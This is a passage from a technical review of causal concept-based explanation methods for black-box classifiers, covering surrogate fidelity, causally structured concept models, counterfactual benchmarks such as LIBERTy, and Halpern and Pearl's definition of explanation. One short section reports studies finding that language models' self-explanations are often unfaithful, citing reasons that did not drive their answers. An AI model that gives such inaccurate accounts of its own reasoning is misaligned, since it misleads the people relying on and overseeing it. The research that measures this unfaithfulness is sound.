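Some of this loss comes from how the CBMs were built and trained rather than from the use of concepts itself. The bird CBM had only seven yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the nape is black, and the fraud CBM had six. The fraud CBM also learned from 460,000 payments, while the black-box models appear to have learned from the full training set of 4.8 million. Moreira and colleagues tried only equal weights for the concept and outcome objectives.

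The bird result is also unstable. On the validation photographs, which the researchers used to choose between trained models, the CBM correctly identified 79.25% of warblers and the black-box model 77.85%. That set has only about 150 warblers, so a model can score higher partly by luck.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that the number of concepts affects accuracy. On Asia, a standard artificial dataset about lung disease, a CBM with all the concepts available predicted shortness of breath with 71.2% accuracy, about the same as the 71.0% of a neural network without concepts. With only the smoking concept, the CBM's accuracy fell to 56.0%.

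Adding a causal model barely changed the accuracy of the concept predictions. DiConStruct with global weights got 75.4% of the bird concepts and 82.6% of the fraud concepts right, compared with 76.1% and 82.3% for networks that predicted only concepts. High accuracy is easy to reach on the fraud concepts because they are rare. In the payments that fraud analysts labelled by hand, always answering "absent" would be right 81.7% of the time. For birds, always giving each concept's more common value would be right 65.9% of the time.

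The fraud concept predictions are still better than random guesses. The network that predicted only concepts ranked a payment with a given concept above one without it about 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### How closely the surrogate matches the model

With a surrogate, any loss from using a short list of concepts is a loss of fidelity to the black box. Moreira and colleagues compared DiConStruct with two models that learn to reproduce the black-box scores. One was a distilled CBM, which has the usual CBM design, and the other was a plain imitator, a neural network that doesn't use concepts.

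The last column of the table shows how much of a baseline's error each surrogate removes. The baseline scores every bird 0, and its fidelity would be about 87% if the black-box scores were all close to 0 or 1 and averaged 12.63%.

| Surrogate for the bird model | Fidelity | Share of the baseline error removed |
|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, global weights | 94.3% | 55% |
| DiConStruct, local weights | 98.8% | 90% |
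| Distilled CBM | 93.9% | 52% |
| Plain imitator | 96.3% | 71% |

DiConStruct with global weights and the distilled CBM performed too similarly to distinguish, given standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Adding causal relations therefore did not measurably reduce fidelity, but using concepts did. The average error was 3.7 points for the plain imitator and 5.7 for DiConStruct with global weights.

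The order is the same for the fraud neural network, with 96.2% for the distilled CBM, 96.6% for global weights, 97.9% for the plain imitator and 99.3% for local weights. We can't calculate a similar baseline here without knowing how widely the scores vary. If they all lay between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, always answering 0.2 would give a fidelity of at least 90%.

### A surrogate that already has the answer

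The local version outperforms even the plain imitator, which is not constrained by concepts, because the local version's weights depend on the score it is supposed to estimate.

An extreme case shows the problem. Suppose "suspicious device" is the only concept, its logit is 2 for two payments, and the output equation has no constant. The weighting function could ignore everything else about the payments and return

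weight = σ⁻¹(y_B) / 2

where y_B is the black-box score. For a payment with a score of 0.9, the weight is 1.1, the output logit is 2.2, and the estimate is exactly 0.9. For a payment with a score of 0.1, the weight is −1.1 and the estimate is exactly 0.1. Fidelity is perfect, but the explanation claims that the same suspicious device raised one score and lowered the other. Real training may not go this far, but measuring fidelity would not reveal it if it did.

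The results for LightGBM, the fraud model built from decision trees, suggest how much the extra input helps. The plain imitator had a fidelity of 90.75%, DiConStruct with global weights about 92%, and the local version about 99.4%. Moreira and colleagues note that the explainers in the high-fidelity group were those that received the score.

Using the black-box score is legitimate in practice, because it is always available by the time someone asks for an explanation. LIME uses black-box scores too, but it has to find one set of weights that fits many altered copies of the input, whereas DiConStruct's local weights can change with every case. The high fidelity of the local weights is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is right. Moreira and colleagues' claim of higher fidelity than other concept-based explainers depends on the local version. They describe the results with global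 weights as comparable.

### Causally reliable CBMs

Two designs from 2025 build the causal graph into the predictor and lose much less accuracy than the joint CBM did. De Felice and colleagues call theirs a causally reliable CBM, or C²BM. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the input into a separate list of numbers for each concept and for the output. These lists serve as the exogenous variables.
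2. The model calculates the concepts without causes directly from their lists.
3. It follows the arrows of the graph and calculates every other variable, including the output, from its direct causes.

The equation for the third step is

V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j

where the sum covers the direct causes of V_i. A second network calculates the weights θ_ij from the list of numbers for V_i, so they differ from case to case, like DiConStruct's local weights. But they never receive the answer, and the output is the actual prediction instead of an imitation of another model's score.

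The graph is supposed to describe the world. A discovery algorithm finds the arrows that the data determine, and a language model with access to relevant documents supplies the rest. De Felice and colleagues criticise DiConStruct for relying on data alone. This is true of its experiments, but the method also accepts graphs from experts.

The table gives the accuracy of the final prediction.

| Dataset | Network without concepts | CBM | C²BM |
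|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, all concepts | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Asia, smoking only | 71.0% | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| Celebrity photographs | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Birds | 60.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 80.0% | 76.6% | 80.5% |

In the second row, the CBM's result suggests that smoking alone predicts shortness of breath poorly, yet C²BM does almost as well with that one concept as with the whole list. Most of the information must therefore reach the output through the weights, which a network calculates from the full input.

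De Felice and colleagues prove that this is possible with any graph. Suppose the output has one cause, with a value of 0.8. A weight of 0.5 gives an output of 0.4, and a weight of 0.9 gives 0.72. Unless the cause is exactly 0, the model can produce any output with the right weight. If there are several causes, it can do the same by setting all but one of the weights to zero.

The C²BM paper also tests the model with deliberately damaged graphs. Accuracy on five artificial datasets stayed within two percentage points of the original results, even after as many arrows had been reversed, added or removed as the graph contained. The paper presents this as robustness, which is fair if the model is only used for prediction. But it also means that good accuracy is no evidence that the graph used to explain a prediction is correct, just as DiConStruct's fidelity was no evidence for its arrows between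 concepts.

### Causal concept graph models

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses the graph to describe how the model reasons, whether or not the world works the same way. In the paper's example, a model might infer smoking from lung cancer and then predict a heart attack from smoking. The arrow from cancer to smoking would correctly describe the model's reasoning, even though lung cancer doesn't cause smoking.

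Their model can learn the graph while it learns to predict. It keeps two copies of every variable and predicts each variable in the first set from the other variables in the second. A table of weights records how strongly each variable depends on each of the others. Training removes weak arrows and penalises cycles, much as NO TEARS does. The model predicts by starting with the variables that have no causes and following the arrows. Engineers can also fix the table in advance to match a graph from a discovery algorithm.

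Dominici and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over the concepts and the final output.

| Dataset | Network without a concept structure | CBM | Causal concept graph model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmark (artificial table) | 90.2% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 79.6% | 79.0% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 94.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% |

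They give one percentage point as an example of a competitive difference, but the gap to the black-box network was 1.3 to 1.9 points on three of the four datasets. The loss on the output could also be larger than the average suggests. Still, these differences are much smaller than the 12 and 16 points that the joint CBM lost in Moreira and colleagues' tests.

The learned arrows need checking, though. In the graph that Dominici and colleagues show for CelebA, "attractive" causes "wearing lipstick", but in one of their counterfactual examples, adding lipstick makes a person attractive. A graph without cycles cannot contain both relations, so the graph and the example presumably come from different trained models.

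### What a correction changes

Arrows between concepts make corrections more useful. In both newer designs, correcting one concept also updates the concepts that depend on it, whereas an ordinary CBM would leave those unchanged.

Dominici and colleagues distorted the input to make the models' predictions worse, then replaced wrong concept values with the true ones. On CelebA, seven corrections raised accuracy on the uncorrected labels by about 15 percentage points. The CBM needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain. Because the inputs were deliberately distorted, the gain on ordinary photographs could be smaller.

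De Felice and colleagues used coloured digits to test whether the right graph helps when the data are misleading. The models classified each digit as odd or even. In training, all the odd digits were green, but in the test the even ones were. The discovery algorithm added an arrow between colour and parity, and the language model removed it. All the models, including C²BM, did badly at first because the network that processes the images had learned to rely on colour. When the researchers supplied the correct digit, C²BM's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model.

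Both papers also report that people can use the graph to block an unwanted influence. De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring rule for CelebA in which attractiveness affects whether a person "should be hired" only by making them "qualified". After they fixed "qualified" by hand, changing "attractive" had no effect on C²BM's decision, but still had a 21.9% effect in a CBM with a linear output.

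This result follows from the graph, which has no other path from attractiveness to hiring. The test changes the concept's value but not the photograph, so the network that calculates the weights still receives information from the face. If it gives attractive faces more favourable weights, the bias will remain and the measured effect will still be zero. The causal concept graph model has the same problem, because each of its predictions can also use information taken directly from the input.

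### Should anyone explain a black box afterwards?

Dominici and colleagues cite an objection to surrogates that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised in 2019. Two models can make the same predictions in different ways, so a surrogate that matches a black-box model's scores may misrepresent how that model works. For the smoker with a predicted risk of 0.77, for example, several pairs of weights reproduced the score, but smoking raised it under only some of them. Dominici and colleagues argue that models with a built-in causal structure avoid this problem.

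A built-in model may predict less well. The newer designs weaken this objection for images, but their tests compare them with neural networks. On the fraud data, LightGBM caught 68.31% of frauds and the neural network 63.35%, so a built-in model that only matched the network would catch a share of frauds about five percentage points lower than LightGBM's. Neither 2025 paper compares its design with decision trees.

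A second reply is that an interpretable model doesn't help explain decisions that a black-box model has already made. If a bank replaces its black-box model with an interpretable one, people can't use the new model to explain why the old one rejected a customer last month. Explaining that rejection requires either a surrogate for the old model or direct experiments on it.

The objection also applies in part to the built-in designs. C²BM's weights produce its prediction, unlike a surrogate's. But when smoking is the only concept, the explanation is one arrow and its weight, and the reader cannot see why the network produced that weight for this patient. A built-in structure accurately describes the last step of the calculation but may leave most of the reasoning hidden in the step before.

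Rudin's objection is a strong reason to prefer a built-in model when that model has a good list of concepts, simple weights and the same accuracy as the black box. In other cases, a surrogate can still be useful if someone has checked its predictions about altered inputs against the black box.

### The cost in time

DiConStruct explains a prediction in one run of its network. Moreira and colleagues give no timings. To calculate attributions for six concepts, DiConStruct sets each concept to two values and recalculates the score 12 times. Each recalculation involves only a few small equations and doesn't use the black-box model again.

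Methods that generate altered inputs have more to do. Bjøru and colleagues needed four edited photographs to answer one question about one woman's age. In a graph of six yes-or-no concepts with all 15 possible arrows between them, the first concept can affect five others, the second four, and so on. Switching each concept once could then require

32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63

altered inputs, each with its own run of the black-box model. If an image generator took one second per picture, the explanation would take about a minute. A doctor reviewing a scan could wait that long, but a shop deciding whether to accept a payment probably could not. The slower method has the advantage that it asks the black-box model itself, while DiConStruct's quick answers come from the surrogate.

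Most of the work in the faster methods comes before the first explanation. For the fraud data, analysts labelled 2,643 payments by hand. Moreira and colleagues trained 50 explainers for each combination of settings, graph and black-box model, or 2,400 in total. A company with one model and one graph would need far fewer, but it would have to retrain the surrogate whenever it changed the black-box model, a step that a built-in explanation avoids.

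Finding a graph can also be slow. Dominici and colleagues could not use their discovery algorithm on CIFAR-10 because it took too much computation. De Felice and colleagues tried asking a language model, with retrieved documents, about all 666 pairs of the 37 variables in Alarm, a patient-monitoring dataset, but stopped after 24 hours. Running a discovery algorithm first leaves the language model with only the undecided pairs.

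## How can an explanation be tested against the model's real behaviour?

One way to test a surrogate's explanation is to change a concept in the input, run the black-box model again, and compare the change in the model's score with the effect stated in the explanation. This test is more direct than measuring fidelity, because a surrogate with high fidelity can still give wrong explanations. Moreira and colleagues did not run this test on DiConStruct.

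Getting the changed input is the hard part, since no hospital has a record of the smoker as she would have been without smoking. Much of the research on this problem uses text, which people and language models can rewrite fairly easily.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

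CaCE(C) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

The causal concept effect is the difference between a model's average output on inputs generated with a concept and its average output on the same inputs generated without it. Suppose an image generator draws the same set of faces twice, once with glasses and once without. If a classifier gives them an average score of 0.60 for "old" with glasses and 0.55 without, the causal concept effect of glasses is 0.05. Medical researchers calculate the same quantity for drugs and call it the average treatment effect.

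CaCE is a global explanation. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, concerns one input:

ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x is the actual input, and x′ is what the input would have been if the concept had taken a different value while all the exogenous variables stayed the same. If the model chooses between several classes, the effect is a list with one number per class. For example, a model might rate a CV as weak, qualified or outstanding with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If lowering the applicant's education changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the effect is (+0.2, 0, −0.2).

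ICaCE is a total effect, because x′ includes whatever else would have changed along with the concept. It also differs from an attribution that a surrogate calculates inside its own SCM, because the black-box model itself produces both scores, so any error must come from x′.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to compare an explanation with the real effects. Error distance measures how far the reported effects are from the real ones. Order-faithfulness measures how often the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the higher effect.

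The measures can disagree. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a high score, and we consider replacing either the device or the delivery address with an ordinary one. The numbers are invented.

| | Effect of an ordinary device | Effect of an ordinary address | Average error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | −0.30 | −0.20 | | |
| Explainer P | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.25 | yes |
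| Explainer Q | −0.24 | −0.26 | 0.06 | no |

Explainer Q has a much smaller error but ranks the wrong concept as more important. To check the order, we subtract the effect of the address from the effect of the device. The result is −0.10 for the black-box model, −0.20 for explainer P and +0.02 for explainer Q, so only explainer P has the right sign. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons in which the explainer's sign matches the model's. A perfect explainer scores 1, and one whose signs are random scores about 0.5.

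Explainer P would be more useful to a reviewer who wants to know which warning sign to check first, and explainer Q to one who wants to estimate the new score. Order-faithfulness also works for methods whose numbers have no fixed scale, since doubling every number leaves the order unchanged.

When the effects are lists, Toker and colleagues average three distances. Cosine distance compares only the lists' directions, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance depends on both. The average therefore has no natural unit, and an error of 0.34 is useful mainly for comparing methods.

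### From edited reviews to generated ones

The benchmark *CEBaB* (2022) contains the edited restaurant reviews on which Gao and Chen later tested MCCE. Annotators edited 2,299 original reviews, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. According to Toker and colleagues, many popular explanation methods often did no better on CEBaB than looking up another review with the desired concept values.

Edited reviews are only approximations, because an annotator who changes the food from good to bad cannot know what the customer would have written after a bad meal. The customer might also have been less forgiving about the service.

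Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used such approximate pairs to train a surrogate. Their Causal Proxy Model P learns to imitate the black-box model N in two situations:

P(x) ≈ N(x)

P(x, with the instruction "food becomes bad") ≈ N(x′)

In one version, the instruction is a special marker at the end of the review. In the other, it is an interchange intervention, which replaces the activations reserved for food with those from a review that criticises the food. This forces the surrogate to keep its information about food in the reserved activations.

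DiConStruct's training has no counterpart to the second objective, which penalises wrong predictions about how the model responds to a change. A Causal Proxy Model needs the changed texts only during training, and they don't have to be human edits. Wu and colleagues also paired each review with a different one that had the same labels except for the concept in question. This gave them 74,574 pairs, compared with 19,684 from human edits. Both kinds of pairs produced better results on CEBaB than earlier methods.

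Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked a language model to edit a text by changing one concept and leaving the confounders, the concepts that affect both the target concept and the text, unchanged. This was the best method they tested on CEBaB, but it requires a call to a language model for every question. To avoid this, they also tested matching, which searches a collection of existing texts for one that resembles the original but has the new concept value.

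They also argued that an explanation method must approximate counterfactuals to be faithful. By their definition, a faithful explanation ranks one concept above another if and only if the first has the larger real effect. Order-faithfulness scores how well a method meets this requirement.

### LIBERTy

For LIBERTy (LLM-based Interventional Benchmark for Explainability with Reference Targets), Toker and colleagues wrote SCMs that generate the texts, so they could calculate what each change would lead to instead of asking people to imagine the changed text.

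| Dataset | Text | The model predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | One of three quality levels | 998 |

Each SCM has at least eight variables. In the workplace violence dataset, for example, a nurse's department depends on gender and race:

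department = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × R + 0.4 + noise

G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and R is a race code that is 0 for African American nurses. The program rounds the result to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry.

One of the original interviews is with James, an African American man who works in psychiatry. Suppose his noise term is 0.8. His department value is then 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. To find the counterfactual for a woman, the program keeps the noise at 0.8 and sets G to 0. The result is 1.2, which rounds to 1, so she works in intensive care, as she does in the published pair. These are the steps of abduction, action and prediction, applied to the process that produced the text.

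The language model GPT-4o then turns the concept values into an interview, using a template and background facts about the person that stay the same in the counterfactual. Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o to choose its words without randomness. Otherwise, the two interviews might also differ by chance, and nobody could tell how much of the change in the explained model's prediction came from the concept.

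Thirteen annotators checked the texts and found 94.2% of the concept values stated or implied. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 on average for how likely the second text was to come from the same person in a parallel world. But GPT-4o writes the whole text again, so details unrelated to the concept can also change. For instance, James has a name, while his female counterpart is just "Nurse". If the model responds to such details, the reference effect includes that response.

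### Which methods came closest

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. The table shows how well seven explanation methods estimated individual effects.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model rewrites the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
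| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a pre-trained language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Matching with a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures for erasure come from three models on the disease dataset, the only dataset where removing a concept clearly means it is absent. The eighth method combines TCAV's concept vectors with Shapley values and gives only global explanations. It ordered concepts correctly in 33% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, compared with 78% to 88% for matching with a fine-tuned model.

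All the matching methods look for the three most similar texts that have the new concept value. The best one measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome, such as the quality of a CV. Toker and colleagues think this model learns what matters for the task and so finds more relevant texts. The method's error was 0.16 when it explained the fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 but 0.48 for GPT-4o, so part of its lead may come from the similarity model's resemblance to one of the models being explained. Even this method put about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order.

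The poor result for rewritten texts reverses the ranking that Gat and colleagues found on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain that human annotators and language models edit short reviews similarly, changing as few words as possible. A method therefore scores better on CEBaB if it edits as a person would. In LIBERTy, a rewritten text must reflect the change's effects under the SCM.

When Toker and colleagues explained GPT-4o's ratings of CVs, rewriting had the lowest error of any method, 0.43. But for Llama 3.1 on the disease dataset, its order-faithfulness was only 0.10, far below random guessing. Perhaps the edits often left Llama's answer unchanged, so the method detected no difference where there was one.

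The choice of prompt also matters slightly. Toker and colleagues used a prompt that names which concepts must stay fixed and which may change, and they describe it as the best of four. In their comparison on CVs, however, its error was 0.57 and another prompt's was 0.54, a difference too small to affect the ranking.

### Does the reference depend on the invented world?

LIBERTy's SCMs do not describe real hospitals or employers. Toker and colleagues argue that the SCMs don't have to, because an explanation should describe the model, whatever patterns it has learned.

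This is a good answer to the complaint that the data are artificial, but the reference effects still depend on the invented equations. Suppose a language model rewrites James's interview so that he is a woman and changes nothing else. Running the black-box model on this text would show how it responds to gender alone. LIBERTy would count the result as wrong if the department also affects the prediction, because in its SCM the woman works in intensive care. The rewriting model was given neither the equations nor the data, so it could not account for this, whereas matching methods draw on texts that follow the equations.

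The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can estimate total effects in a particular population. This suits a patient who asks what would have changed her result, but an auditor who asks whether a hiring model uses gender needs the effect of changing gender while the other concepts are held fixed. The same SCMs could produce a reference for that effect.

The distinction may also have hurt the methods that match on concepts. They look for texts in which the other concepts are the same, so they tend to hold fixed the concepts that LIBERTy allows to change.

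LIBERTy also does not score the arrows between concepts. In the earlier payment example, where a suspicious device leads to an unusual address, the total effects of the two concepts were 0.74 and 0.30. An explainer that returned these two numbers and a graph with no arrow between the concepts would get a perfect result on both measures. None of the eight methods returns a causal graph, so the results don't show whether explainers such as DiConStruct find the right one. Toker and colleagues know every arrow in their SCMs, so they could add a test for this.

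### Building the test into training

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) intervene on concepts during training. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net, converts an existing model's activations into one vector per concept. Each vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how the concept appears in this case. A new output layer h computes the output from these vectors alone.

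Let M be the vectors for one input, Y the output of an expert, and h(0) the output when every vector is zero. Let Δ_j be the contribution of concept j on its own:

Δ_j = h(only concept j switched on) − h(0)

Training encourages the network to meet three criteria:

- Necessity: h(M with an absent concept switched on) = h(M). An absent concept should have no effect.
- Sufficiency: h(0) + the sum of Δ_j over the present concepts = Y. The present concepts should be enough to produce the expert's output.
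- Additivity, which Rountree and colleagues call independence: h(M) − h(0) = the sum of Δ_j over all concepts.

A further objective keeps the change from depending on only one concept. If two concepts are present, each should account for at least half of the total change when measured on its own. To switch on an absent concept, the program uses a second model that has learned what the concept's vector looks like when the concept is present.

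The researchers then measured how much of the effect on the output passed through concepts that were present. They compared CCW-Net with earlier designs and with the same network trained without the causal objectives.

| Task | CCW-Net | Without the causal objectives | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird photographs | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

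In the aircraft task, a simulated plane follows another one. The concepts are lead pursuit (pointing ahead of the other plane), lag pursuit (pointing behind it), climb and dive, and exactly two are present at any time. The earlier design, CW-Net, got 91.2% of the pursuit concepts and 98.2% of the climb and dive concepts right, compared with 95.7% and 99.3% for CCW-Net. But in CW-Net, the concepts that were present accounted for only half of the effect on the output, as we would expect if all four concepts mattered equally. Identifying concepts accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that the output depends on the right ones.

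Most of CCW-Net's improvement comes from its design. A concept with a zero vector adds nothing to the output layer's sum, so absent concepts have little influence from the start. The causal objectives added 6.4 percentage points in the aircraft task, where the uncertainty ranges barely overlap, and 2.3 in the driving game.

A test with a placebo, an extra concept that should not matter, gives better evidence for the objectives. In the aircraft task, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect without the objectives and 28.2% with them. This is a large improvement, but an explanation that attributes more than a quarter of the effect to a placebo is still misleading. Each vector in this test had 16 numbers, which gives ample capacity for concept leakage.

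In the driving game, CCW-Net achieved its good result but copied the expert's actions less accurately than CW-Net. With one number per concept, its squared error was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both could complete the track. With 16 numbers per concept, the error fell to 0.0031, but the share carried by the concept that was present also fell, to 71.9%.

### What the percentages measure

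To assess a plane in lead pursuit that is climbing, Rountree and colleagues find similar situations in which the plane is in lead pursuit but diving. They then replace the concept vectors from one kind of situation with those from the other, and record how much each replacement changes the pitch and roll commands. The result for "lead pursuit" therefore comes from comparisons in which the plane is in lead pursuit both before and after. So the 94.5% in the aircraft results measures how much of the change passes through present concepts whose labels have stayed the same, not the effect of removing a present concept.

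Rountree and colleagues allow for this because they want a vector to describe how a concept appears as well as whether it is present. But under Marconato and colleagues' definition, a concept's value should not change while the property stays the same. The 94.5% figure could therefore include some of the leakage that this definition is meant to rule out.

The effects are also effects on CCW-Net's decision, which the new output layer makes using activations from the original model. The original model only supplies those activations, so explaining its own behaviour would still require changing its input and running it again.

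### Can the absence of a concept be a reason?

Rountree and colleagues assume that absent concepts should have no effect, but people often treat an absence as a reason. In Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example, the absence of fatigue counted against the diagnosis. In Moreira and colleagues' payment example, the absence of a good customer history made fraud more likely. A network that fully met the necessity criterion could not represent either case.

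The necessity criterion can even remove the effect of a concept that is present. Two payments might be identical except that only one comes from a suspicious device. Under the criterion, switching on "suspicious device" for the payment from the ordinary device should not change its score. But switching it on turns this payment into the other one, so both must get the same score and the device cannot affect the model's output.

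This conflict did not arise in the tests with the causal objectives, because the concepts there exclude one another. A plane cannot climb and dive at once, so the network can learn to ignore "dive" when it is switched on for a climbing plane, without ignoring real dives. Engineers could do the same elsewhere by adding a concept for each absence, such as "no customer history". This would double the list of 112 bird concepts.

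The result for birds is also less damaging to the earlier design, an ordinary CBM, than it looks. Absent concepts carried 58.4% of the effect in that model, but an average photograph had about 105 absent concepts and only 7 present ones. Each present concept therefore carried about 6% of the effect, and each absent one about 0.6%. The test also set each concept to absent, which changes little when the concept's value is already close to zero. To find out whether the absence of a yellow belly was a reason for the prediction, the researchers would have had to set that concept to present.

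### Testing a language model's own explanation

When language models explain their answers, they usually name concepts. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests these explanations by identifying which concepts in a question have the greatest effect on the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions them. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and cites her lack of experience. If changing her gender changes the answer but giving her more experience doesn't, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds reasonable.

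The test shows how explanations are wrong as well as how often. An explanation can leave out a concept that changes the model's answer, or cite one that doesn't. The researchers tested three language models on two sets of questions, found that plausible explanations could be unfaithful, and identified patterns in how they went wrong.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used a different kind of test, which checks whether a model's explanation is consistent with its later answers. For instance, a researcher can ask a model to rewrite a text so that its answer should change, then ask it to judge the new text. The researchers found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task, and concluded that people should not trust such explanations in general. Newer models may do better, but someone would have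 to repeat the tests to find out.

LIBERTy's texts could be used for this, because they come with the changed versions that the tests require. Toker and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-4o's ratings of CVs respond to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in its probabilities. The average was 0.73 for work experience, 0.68 for education, 0.42 for race and 0.21 for gender. If GPT-4o's explanations of these ratings are faithful, they should usually give experience and education as the main reasons, but also mention race when changing it alters the rating.

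## How much of the causal model should a person be shown?

For a payment with six concepts, DiConStruct can return a graph with up to 21 weighted arrows, six concept values and six attributions. Someone with only seconds to approve or block the payment can't study all of that. Karimi argues that correct answers require the whole true SCM, but an explainer can calculate with the whole model and show only the part that answers the user's question. To choose that part, we need a definition of an explanation and evidence about how people use explanations.

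### Halpern and Pearl's definition

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) defines an explanation relative to what a person already knows. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If she knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but not where he worked, the explanation is that he spent years in asbestos manufacturing. If she already knows about his job but not about the danger of asbestos, the explanation is that asbestos causes lung cancer.

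Halpern and Pearl represent her knowledge as the set K of all situations she considers possible. In the basic version, she knows the causal model and is unsure only about the exogenous variables. A set of values X = x then explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

- The outcome occurs in every situation in K, because she already knows that it happened.
- In every situation in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome.
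- No smaller set of values meets the second condition.
- X = x is true in some situations in K and false in others, so she considers it possible but doesn't already know it.

If the reader doesn't know the causal model either, the explanation becomes a pair (ψ, X = x), where ψ is a piece of causal information, such as "the model blocks any payment from a suspicious device". An arrow therefore belongs in the explanation if the reader doesn't know about it and needs it to see how the facts led to the outcome. An analyst who has worked with a fraud model for years may need only a concept value, while a new colleague may need the arrow as well.

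The definition is easier to apply to a decision than to a score. Almost any change to a concept would change a score of 0.8 slightly, so it is more useful to ask why the score was high enough to block the payment.

### Two reasons, each enough on its own

Suppose a model blocks a payment if the device is suspicious or the delivery address is unusual, and a payment has both warning signs. Neither sign causes the other. In DiConStruct's terms, with invented weights and logits of 2 for "present" and −2 for "absent", the output equation could be

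output = 5 + 3 × device + 3 × address

| Device | Address | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| suspicious | unusual | 17 | 1.000 |
| ordinary | unusual | 5 | 0.993 |
| suspicious | ordinary | 5 | 0.993 |
| ordinary | ordinary | −7 | 0.001 |

Changing either concept alone lowers the score by only 0.007, so both attributions are close to zero. With a strict yes-or-no rule, they would be exactly zero. The bar chart is almost empty for a payment the model classifies with certainty, although changing both concepts would lower the score by 0.999. The graph is more helpful because it has two strong arrows into the score, but few readers could work out from them that either sign alone was enough.

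Halpern and Pearl describe the same problem using two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn it down. They solve it by letting us change other variables when we test for a cause. To test whether the suspicious device is a cause, we first change the address to an ordinary one. The model then blocks the payment if the device is suspicious and approves it if not, so the suspicious device is a cause of the block. Reversing the roles shows that the address is also a cause.

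The test restricts which other changes are allowed, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. Here, the model must still block the payment after the address is changed, as long as the device stays suspicious. It does, so the test is valid.

Whether either cause is an explanation depends on what the reviewer knows. If she knows the rule and the decision but nothing else about the payment, K contains three situations: only the device is suspicious, only the address is unusual, or both. "The device was suspicious" and "the address was unusual" each meet all four conditions. If she already knows about the device, only the address is new to her. If she knows about both, she needs an explanation only if she doesn't know the rule.

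The definition can therefore produce an explanation too short for someone who wants to change the decision. A reviewer who is told only about the device might phone the customer, confirm that the device is his, and expect the model to approve the payment. She also needs to know that the address alone would have blocked it.

Shapley values avoid the zeros but lose the same information. With a payment that has neither sign as the baseline, each sign receives a credit of 0.5. But each would also receive 0.5 if the model blocked only payments with both signs, and then clearing up either one would be enough to unblock the payment. Halpern and Pearl's definition can distinguish the two rules. When both signs are necessary for the block, and the block might also have had some unrelated cause, only the two signs together are an explanation.

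The zeros also depend on the graph. If a thief's device leads to the unusual address, making the device ordinary makes the address ordinary too, and the total effect of the device is −0.999.

An explainer could tell the reviewer that "the device was suspicious or the address was unusual". Halpern and Pearl do not allow explanations joined by "or", partly because they found no good way to define which parts are superfluous. They suggest adding a variable to the model instead, which here would be "at least one warning sign". Switching this variable off would reverse the decision, so it would receive a large attribution.

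Adding variables can also create empty explanations. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that sometimes has no picture for unknown reasons. If the model includes a named variable for those reasons, that variable can formally explain the missing picture. An explainer with a concept called "other risk factors" could likewise meet the definition of an explanation without telling the reviewer anything useful.

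### What has to be left alone

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that an explanation should also state which variables nobody may interfere with. He reuses the earlier loan example, in which income plus five times savings must reach $225,000. Savings equal 30% of income, plus an amount he treats as an initial deposit.

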